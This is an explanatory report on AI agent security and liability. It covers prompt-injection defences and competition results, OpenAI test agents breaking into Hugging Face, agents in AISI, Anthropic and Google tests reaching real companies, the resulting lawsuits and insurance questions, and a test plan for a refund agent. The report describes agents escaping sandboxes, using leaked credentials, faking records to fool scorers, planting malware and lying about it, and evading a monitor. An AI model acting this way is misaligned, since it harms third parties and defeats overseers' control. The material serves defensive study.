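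The hidden instructions can still spoil the summary, for example by making it blank. FIDES therefore protects the agent's actions better than the accuracy of what it writes. For tasks that depend on an email's content, such as checking whether it asks for a meeting, the design lets the second model answer with only yes or no, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with simulated attacks. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. The checks alone were therefore enough to stop every injection in the test, and the placeholders matter mainly because they let the agent finish more of its work with the checks on.

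With no attack under way, adding checks to an ordinary agent cut its completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on messaging tasks, but hardly changed it on travel tasks. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with checks completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and 16% more when both used o1, a model that reasons at greater length. The basic agent was presumably also subject to the checks, since FIDES would otherwise have had to beat near-perfect banking scores.

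How much the placeholders themselves reduce performance is less clear. Costa and colleagues report that with its checks turned off, FIDES loses 6.3% of an ordinary agent's performance. That is hard to reconcile with their breakdown, in which FIDES in that mode completes 65.0% of the banking tasks and 63.8% of the messaging tasks, and falls more than 11 percentage points behind the ordinary agent in all four areas. Newer models might handle placeholders better, as the improvement with o1 suggests.

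The zero also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, so every place an attack could appear was labelled in advance. A company would have to label its own email, documents and databases, and write policies for each tool. It would also need to check every route by which data could leave. EchoLeak used a web request made while Copilot was displaying or fetching content, which a policy covering only sent emails would have missed. Even so, a rule enforced by an ordinary program is much stronger protection than relying on the model to resist malicious instructions, because rewording an email doesn't change its label.

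### How often injections succeed

The largest published measurement from 2026 comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with government institutes and AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

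Participants could plant text in one place that the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. To succeed, they normally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and then hide it from the user in its final answer. Participants succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that used software tools for jobs such as shopping or finance, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

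The headline rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because most scenarios didn't count an attack as successful if the agent's final answer revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate. Even the more resistant models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in 1% to 3%. Concealment matters much less when the agent has already sent the money or leaked the file than when a user could still step in and undo the action.

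The 0.5% figure is also a rate per attempt, so a determined attacker who keeps trying can have a much higher chance of eventually succeeding. Participants could keep revising their attacks, and successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker making 1,000 of them would almost certainly succeed at least once. But the chances clearly varied by task, since participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios. A company would learn more from knowing which of its agent's tasks resemble those 13 than from the average rate.

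Attacks that work on a resistant model are especially valuable to attackers because they often work on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks developed against the weakest models seldom worked on the strongest. Choosing a resistant model therefore helps, but the agent still needs limits on what it can do.

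The newest of these models date from late 2025, and most of the 13 ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off to put them all on similar terms. Newer or differently configured models may do better. In the replayed attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on its predecessor. The March figures are a baseline rather than a current ranking, because Gray Swan has continued the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

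Attackers in the competition could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for, while someone emailing a stranger's assistant would usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent. A real attacker who could exchange several messages with it might do better, but the competition didn't test that.

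It also did not measure how many hostile messages reach companies' agents or how much money a successful attack costs. Dziemian and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a meaningful risk for an agent that processes thousands of outside items a day. That is true if many of the items are hostile. If an agent reads 5,000 emails in a day and only one contains an attack, a 0.5% success rate means a 1-in-200 chance of a successful injection that day. The expected number of successes would be 25 only if all 5,000 emails contained attacks.

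## Hugging Face: one company's agents break into another

EchoLeak has no known victim, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack, and OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until a week after it ended. Hugging Face and OpenAI would have very different insurance claims, and both would depend on what happened and who knew about it.

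Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. METR had AI agents do much of the reading and calls them "often-unreliable", so its counts are best treated as estimates.

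### What the agents were doing

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out such attacks. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

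Some of the tasks were impossible because they involved flaws that nobody could exploit. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. The agents then got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

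METR estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent carried out most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

The agents used Hugging Face logins already exposed on the internet, along with flaws in the site's own systems. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the site's data-processing servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of connected machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

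Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many already knew how to produce the flag by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR's explanation is better supported, because its staff could read the agents' reasoning while Hugging Face had only logs of their actions. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

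### What the break-in damaged

Hugging Face's later timeline covers about 17,600 actions by the agents. Schneier (2026) quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with this test or a similar one. It found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or software. OpenAI adds that agents copied some private data into public areas of the site.

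The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a customer's account on another platform, which OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI found no evidence of wider harm to either platform.

Reuters wrote in August that this and similar incidents at other AI developers had caused no reported damage. Hugging Face still rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. It hasn't published the cost, but restoring systems was Marks and Spencer's largest expense after its cyberattack.

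Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an openly available model on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days. A company that plans to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that the model's safeguards will not block the work.

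### What each company knew, and when

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI takes it offline. |
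| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, which is a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation. |
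| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement. |

Hugging Face therefore detected, stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out OpenAI's discovery as his favourite detail. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, then learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

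Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's report as an admission that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could, in hindsight, have prompted a faster response. It also says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They had removed the exposed credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and reported a flaw to the software's developer. The agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw.

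### The victim's cover

*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, discusses how insurance might respond to an attack like this one. It covers typical policy wordings rather than either company's policies, so its conclusions apply to any business in a similar position.

As the victim, Hugging Face has the easier insurance claim. Stewarts writes that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access, whoever or whatever is responsible, and insurers have not widely adopted AI exclusions that would remove this cover. Some of the logins the agents used at Hugging Face were valid, as was the token the agent used at PocketOS. But PocketOS had chosen to run that agent, whereas Hugging Face had never let these agents into its internal systems, and the users whose logins had leaked had not lent them to anyone.

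A legal commentary on Mondaq is less confident, arguing that insurers did not write current policies with fully autonomous systems in mind and that it is "far from clear" whether an agent's activity meets the trigger. This doubt seems overstated for a victim, because the usual trigger is unauthorised access, regardless of who or what the intruder is. The distinction would matter if a policy defined unauthorised access as something done by a "person", so it is worth checking for that word before buying.

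An insurer may still need to know who was behind an attack. Stewarts notes that policies now widely exclude state-sponsored attacks, following bulletins from the Lloyd's of London insurance market in 2022 and 2024. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model had attacked it or who was running it, so an insurer could not yet have ruled out state sponsorship.

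An insurer that pays a victim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. The operator may therefore face a claim even if the victim is fully insured and does not want to sue.

### The operator's cover

An operator in OpenAI's position could need cover for its own losses, such as the cost of rebuilding the systems its agents had damaged, and for claims by others. Claims by others are harder to match to a policy, and Stewarts considers three types.

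The operator's cyber policy will not automatically cover an attack on someone else. It may if it includes cover for system failure and the facts fit the policy's definition of one. But an agent that keeps working inside another company's network is hard to describe as a failure of the operator's system, because the operator's systems may all have been working at the time of the attack.

Errors and omissions insurance, which covers liability for faulty or negligent services and technology, generally requires an alleged wrongful act. The claimant must show that the operator did something it should not have done, or failed to do something reasonably expected of it. Stewarts thinks showing that an agent "went rogue" is unlikely to be enough. The claimant would normally have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the attack.

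General liability insurance may cover claims from people who have no contract with the operator. Coverage would depend largely on the legal basis of the claim, and insurers have begun to add broad AI exclusions to these policies.

OpenAI's timeline could support either side of a negligence argument. A claimant could point to the alert in June, the decision to let the test continue and the discovery in July that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after that discovery. OpenAI could argue in its defence that it had repaired the weaknesses it knew about and could not have repaired one that nobody had discovered. But a company that tests agents' hacking ability with safeguards off should expect them to find unknown flaws, which weakens that defence. Later operators will find the defence harder to use because they can read OpenAI's report.

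### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that the group relies on California's anti-hacking statute and Unfair Competition Law. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit.

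Hugging Face isn't a party to the LASST case, as Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* points out. LASST argues that it can sue because it spent staff time and money dealing with the incident. A court might reject that argument without deciding who is responsible for an agent's actions.

Florida's attorney general has also sued, asking for a ban on developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. The suit names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Claims against managers personally fall under directors' and officers' insurance, where Stewarts expects many of the same questions about exclusions and wrongful acts.

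California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November with a complaint accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. These losses of control were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

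The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until staff intervened. If this is true, it could hurt an operator more than the original escape, because the controls failed to stop an agent already known to be misbehaving.

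These cases may help establish what counts as reasonable care, but none is a claim by Hugging Face for its costs, and none directly tests whether an operator's insurer must compensate a victim.

### Whose intent counts

Many policies exclude harm that the policyholder causes on purpose. Even without such an exclusion, an insurer may argue that public policy forbids paying for deliberate wrongdoing, because someone who can insure against the consequences of harming others has less reason to avoid it. But an agent can carry out what looks like a deliberate attack when nobody at the company wanted one.

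The agents' records would look bad if an employee had written them. One agent reasoned that using a leaked credential to attack Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but would serve the goal. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their tasks and joined in anyway. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contained faked records of an agent's actions. The agents' reasoning is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession", because they wrote it while deciding what to do.

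Evidence also suggests that the agents did not set out to do harm. In the cases METR saw, the reasoning behind the faked records was about fooling the automated scorer, never people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. But a burglar who only photographs documents still meant to enter the building. Whether the exclusion applies could therefore depend on whether it requires intent to act or intent to cause harm.

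Even if an agent can intend something, an insurer would have to show that its intention counts as the company's. The argument for attribution is that companies always act through others, and courts already treat some employees' knowledge as the company's own. The operator also chooses the agent's goal, training and safeguards, and benefits when the agent succeeds. If an agent's decisions never counted as the operator's, a company could use agents to take risks that it could not insure if its managers took them.

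Stewarts argues the opposing case, that intent is a state of a human mind, so a policyholder should start from the position that an agent's autonomous conduct is not the policyholder's own intentional wrongdoing. This is advice on what to argue, and no court has yet endorsed it for AI agents. Existing insurance practice offers some support. Cover for data theft by employees would be worth little if every employee's intent counted as the employer's. Courts and policies have to distinguish between people whose intentions count as the company's and those whose don't, and an agent in a test looks more like a junior employee than a director.

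The case against attribution is stronger when nobody asked for an attack. If a manager had told an agent to break into a competitor, the manager's own intention would be enough for attribution.

An insurer could also look at the people who ran the agent rather than the agent's state of mind. LASST alleges that OpenAI intentionally weakened its safeguards and supervised the agents poorly. It also claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California similarly alleges that OpenAI deliberately tested risky models in an unsafe environment, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays an NBC News report.

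Errors and omissions cover requires an alleged wrongful act, so an allegation of carelessness helps bring the loss within the policy. But an allegation that managers knew what would happen could take it out again. OpenAI switched off the safeguards on purpose, but an exclusion for intended harm should apply only if it chose to attack Hugging Face, not if it only chose to run a risky test.

LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). A court could agree and still find that OpenAI intended no harm, just as an employer can be liable for a delivery driver's crash without having intended it. The anti-hacking claim may tie responsibility more closely to intent, because California's statute is largely aimed at people who act knowingly. If the court decides that the agents' knowledge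 counts as OpenAI's, insurers will probably cite the decision in disputes over exclusions.

Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. He describes both as experiments that escaped the lab. The comparison is weaker on intent, because Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents.

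### One event or many

Even if an insurer accepts that a loss is covered, the payment can depend on aggregation, the rule that decides whether several losses under one policy count as one event or many. Stewarts points out that thousands of agent actions might count as a single event, several attacks or a series of events with one cause.

Suppose an agent breaks into a software supplier, and 40 of the supplier's customers each lose $60,000 and claim it from the agent's operator. The claims total $2.4 million. The operator's policy has a retention of $100,000 for each event and a limit of $5 million. If the losses count as one event, the operator bears the first $100,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $2.3 million. If they count as 40 events, the insurer pays nothing, because each loss is smaller than the retention.

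With larger losses, the operator may prefer to have them counted as 40 events instead of one. If each customer lost $400,000, the total would be $16 million, and the insurer would pay its $5 million limit for a single event. For 40 events it would pay $300,000 each, or $12 million, provided the limit applied to each event separately. A $5 million cap on total payments for the year would remove the advantage. A buyer should test the wording against both small and large losses, since it can't know beforehand which it will have.

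The facts at Hugging Face could support treating the losses as one event or as several. The agents came from the same set of tests, shared a message board and sometimes waited for one another's permission to proceed, which suggests a single event. But they had separate tasks, exploited several flaws and affected customers of two other companies. A policy clause that groups losses by cause would probably combine more of them than one that groups them by event, because one badly designed test could lead to break-ins weeks apart.

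California's lawsuit raises a similar counting problem. The state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. Each entity would owe $2,500 if the whole break-in counted as one violation, or $44 million if each of the 17,600 recorded actions counted as one.

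## UK government tests of agents, and what a penetration test misses

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and other agents also attacked real targets during tests in 2026. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies what advanced AI models can do, found that agents it was testing had tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software. AISI published the number of runs as well as the number of failures, so outsiders can judge how strong the evidence is about how often agents behave this way.

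### The runs of July 2026

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. According to OpenAI (2026), each agent had to take over three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but gave them no rules for using the internet, which it had left open so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the models' full abilities.

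In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations, taking 19 such actions by AISI's count. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent found a public software project and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code and used fake identities to pressure the maintainers to accept it. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to vouch for the change. A maintainer refused to approve the change. The sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*.

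AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had been watching the test as it ran. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

Some of the agents had faulty instructions, which led them to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. This probably encouraged them to look for one outside the limits, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

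### Two different questions

A penetration test checks whether an attacker can get in, but a test of an agent must also measure how often the agent does harm when nobody attacks. AISI's agents used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given them and did not break out of the machines that held them, so a penetration test of those machines might have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a penetration tester at PocketOS might have found the powerful token in the wrong file, but could not have estimated how often a coding agent would use it to delete a database.

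The two questions also need different amounts of evidence. One successful break-in is enough to expose a weakness in a server, but one harmful run shows only that an agent can do harm. Because the same agent may act differently the next time, a run without harm is very weak evidence that it is safe.

Red teaming an agent means deliberately trying, usually repeatedly, to make it break its rules or cause harm. Participants in the Gray Swan competition did this on a large scale by planting instructions for agents to read. The results are good evidence of how well agents resist a persistent attacker. They can't be used to estimate how often an agent would delete something by itself, because every attempt involved an attacker.

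### What 10 failures in 122 runs can show

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, is about 4.5% to 14.4%.

That calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that its own model reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public. One failure could therefore lead to more, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

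The rate of misbehaviour also varied widely between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models did not misbehave in any of their combined 44 runs. The overall rate would probably have been higher if AISI had used Mythos 5 in more of the runs.

The clean runs don't show that those five models are safe. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, or about 7% for 44 clean runs. The five models averaged fewer than nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still have a failure rate of more than a quarter.

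Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one of them fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. Testers can run many short tasks at once, but long ones take a lot of computer time. If every run lasted as long as AISI's worst sequence, 30,000 runs would take about 118 years of it.

None of these figures is a rate for agents in ordinary use, because AISI had told the agents to attack something, given them internet access and turned off the filters. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

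But agents also push past limits in work unrelated to hacking. In September 2026, Anthropic published simulated tests that included software engineering and data tasks an agent could complete only by probing or breaking a barrier around its workspace. Mythos 5 tried to cross the barrier in 59% of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic designed the tasks to provoke this behaviour, so these aren't everyday rates either. The results suggest that a company should test what its agent does when it can't finish a job, even if the job is harmless.

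### Why a good result can stop applying

An agent's test result depends on its model, instructions, tools and permissions, and a company may change any of these in a routine update.

In Anthropic's simulations, how often an agent took severely harmful actions depended heavily on the model. In an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one such action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code, in 82% of 150 runs. Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. An upgrade can also raise the rate, which was 22% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 39% for Opus 4.8. An automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the differences between models are more informative than the absolute rates, though Anthropic is cautious even about the exact ranking.

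Small changes to what an agent reads can matter just as much. Anthropic replayed part of a run in which Opus 4.7 had come across a real company's website. The agent interacted with the company's system in about 69% of replays. When Anthropic added a notice to the system's output saying access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The published percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If that is the correct number, the true rate with the operator's note could still be as high as 6%.

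Someone tidying up the instructions can also delete a line that prevents harm. A new tool can open a route that testers never tried, as internet access did at AISI. A higher spending limit may make each mistake more expensive even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

The supplier's own testing may not catch a model getting worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure and one without. It released the version trained without those tasks because employees found it more usable and its safety tests showed only a small decline, within the variation Anthropic had seen before. Anthropic now calls leaving out that training a mistake. A customer running a few hundred tests would probably have missed such a small decline. Customers should at least ask their supplier for a fixed version of the model and for notice before the version changes.

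The result is weaker still if the model detects the test, because it may then behave better than it otherwise would. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that such awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where their written reasoning described the setting as fake. They were right, so they might behave better in real use. But models can also wrongly conclude that a setting is fake, and several did so in tests during 2026.

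### Tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs had reached three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

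All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for several large AI developers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. Google's Gemini entered three more companies during one of Irregular's evaluations in May, as The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports.

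| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company with a similar name for its fictional target. It copied user data and deleted an account. | It carried on after recognising that the company was real. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the agent used credentials leaked by one of them. | PyPI removed the code within an hour. The agent kept describing the internet as simulated. |
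| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. | It stopped after concluding that the target was real. |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its own target unreachable, then entered a third party's machine and collected credentials. | It used up its processing budget. |
| Google Gemini | Guessed one company's password and used credentials that were publicly available online to enter two others. | Google says it stopped each time after recognising that the company was real. |

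OpenAI and Meta had similar cases. An OpenAI model exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Scientific American reports that a Meta model with accidental internet access exploited a vulnerability at another company. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta said its model had not escaped a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack.

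Google did not announce its incidents because it thought the model had done no damage, though it made sure the three companies knew. But Gemini stopped only after it had got in. Getting in by guessing a password is an intrusion even if nothing is damaged, and the victim has to investigate what the intruder saw. Victims also can't be relied on to detect intrusions themselves. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed anything.

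Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the frequency at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic first counted six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Most of the runs behind both figures presumably never brought the agent into contact with a real company. Once Opus 4.7 had found one, it went further in 69% of replays. An average can be low because a situation is rare, even if harm is likely when it arises, and a small change in the setup could make the situation common.

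The number of incidents is also unclear. Irregular describes the cases at different developers as one underlying issue, and The Record points out that Irregular's account gives no total. An insurer and a policyholder could likewise disagree over whether to count one faulty exercise or each company that an agent entered.

### Isolation, scope and permission

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models. In September it withdrew part of that judgement because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the setting look more real, the agent acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even so, Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the test machines had been cut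 off from the internet as intended. That makes isolation the most dependable fix, and testers can check it from inside the machine before each series of runs.

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. AISI left internet access open for the same reason and now plans to limit which parts of the internet its agents can reach. Few businesses face this dilemma, because an agent that answers customers or pays invoices can usually be tested without internet access.

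Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Monitoring a hacking test is hard because the logs are full of attacks that the testers asked for. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the system flagged about 50%. A simple alarm on any connection to an unapproved address would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

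Testers also need to define the scope precisely. Anthropic had set no limits on where its models could look for the flag, and AISI had set limits without explaining how they applied to the internet. Irregular normally checks that its fictional company names don't belong to anyone, but it missed a little-known website. It now wants to repeat the check before each run, because people keep registering new addresses.

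The biggest difference between agent tests and ordinary penetration tests is permission. A penetration tester works with the consent of the system's owner, and a client can't consent for a system that belongs to someone else. Opus 4.7 almost never considered this. When Anthropic asked it during the replayed attack whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, it answered every time that it had no permission. A human tester who found that the target belonged to someone else would be expected to stop and call the client. Agents can't yet be trusted to do so, so the network has to enforce the limits.

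An agent also needs a working way to abandon its task. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to do so when it detected that it had broken its own target, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake. It tried seven more times during the run. A working command might have prevented the intrusion.

### A test plan for a refund agent

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to process 20,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads a customer's email, looks up the order and can refund up to £200 to the card used for the purchase. Staff handle larger refunds. The figures are invented, but the method would suit many agents that handle money.

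The retailer first decides what counts as failure. It might tolerate a wrong refund of up to £200 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Sending money to a different card or revealing another customer's details would be much more serious.

It then builds a copy of the system with invented customers and a dummy payment service. The copy has its own credentials and no connection to the internet or live systems. Any attempt to reach an outside address stops the test automatically, and a named employee can stop it at any time. The agent can always hand a request to staff.

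| Stage | What the testers do | Amount | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Use the agent's credential to request a £201 refund, a refund to a new card and another customer's order | Once per weakness, and again after repairs | The system refuses every request |
| Routine requests | Give the agent varied requests based on past cases, with nobody attacking | 3,000 runs | No wrong refunds and no serious failures |
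| Blocked tasks | Remove orders, shut down the payment service, send duplicate claims and demand refunds that the rules forbid | 500 runs | The agent refuses or hands over every request |
| Red teaming | Hide instructions in emails, attachments and order notes, and revise them after each failure | Two weeks | No attack gets past the limits on money and data |
| Supervised launch | Have staff approve every refund | One month | Staff find wrong proposals in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests |

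The 3,000 routine runs must differ from one another. Running 50 old emails 60 times each would test the agent on only 50 situations. Testers should also reset the system after each run, so that one agent can't leave anything for the next. They should count failures from the payment records instead of the agent's own summary.

With 3,000 clean runs, the retailer can be fairly confident that the agent makes no more than about 20 wrong refunds a month, which would cost at most £4,000. Another 27,000 clean runs would lower those limits to about two refunds and £400, but the improvement may not justify the expense of the extra testing.

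For the serious failures, tightening permissions is a better use of effort than doing more test runs. The payment service can reject any card except the original, and the order system can show the agent only orders that belong to the customer who wrote in. The penetration test can check both rules quickly, and they work whichever model the agent uses.

The supervised launch avoids the problem of models recognising tests, because the requests are real. The retailer should slip in a few deliberately wrong refunds to check that staff read what they approve.

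If the retailer changed the model or its instructions, it would have to repeat the routine, blocked and red-team stages, then run a shorter supervised period. A new tool or a wider permission would also require a new penetration test. If the retailer raised the refund limit to £2,000, the same 20 wrong refunds could cost £40,000 a month, and it would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring that monthly figure back down to £4,000.

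## Railway's changes after the deletion, and the controls an agent needs

The limits on cards and orders would protect the retailer whichever model its refund agent used. Railway had too few limits of this kind on its API when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database. Railway has since added several protections, but not all of them would have helped PocketOS.

### What Railway changed

Railway's main change was to delay permanent deletion. A week after the incident, it announced in *Changelog #0288* that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab says Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. With these delays in place, the agent could still have deleted the volume, but PocketOS could have restored it. Crane raised the alarm within minutes, so his customers might have had their records back that afternoon instead of on Monday.

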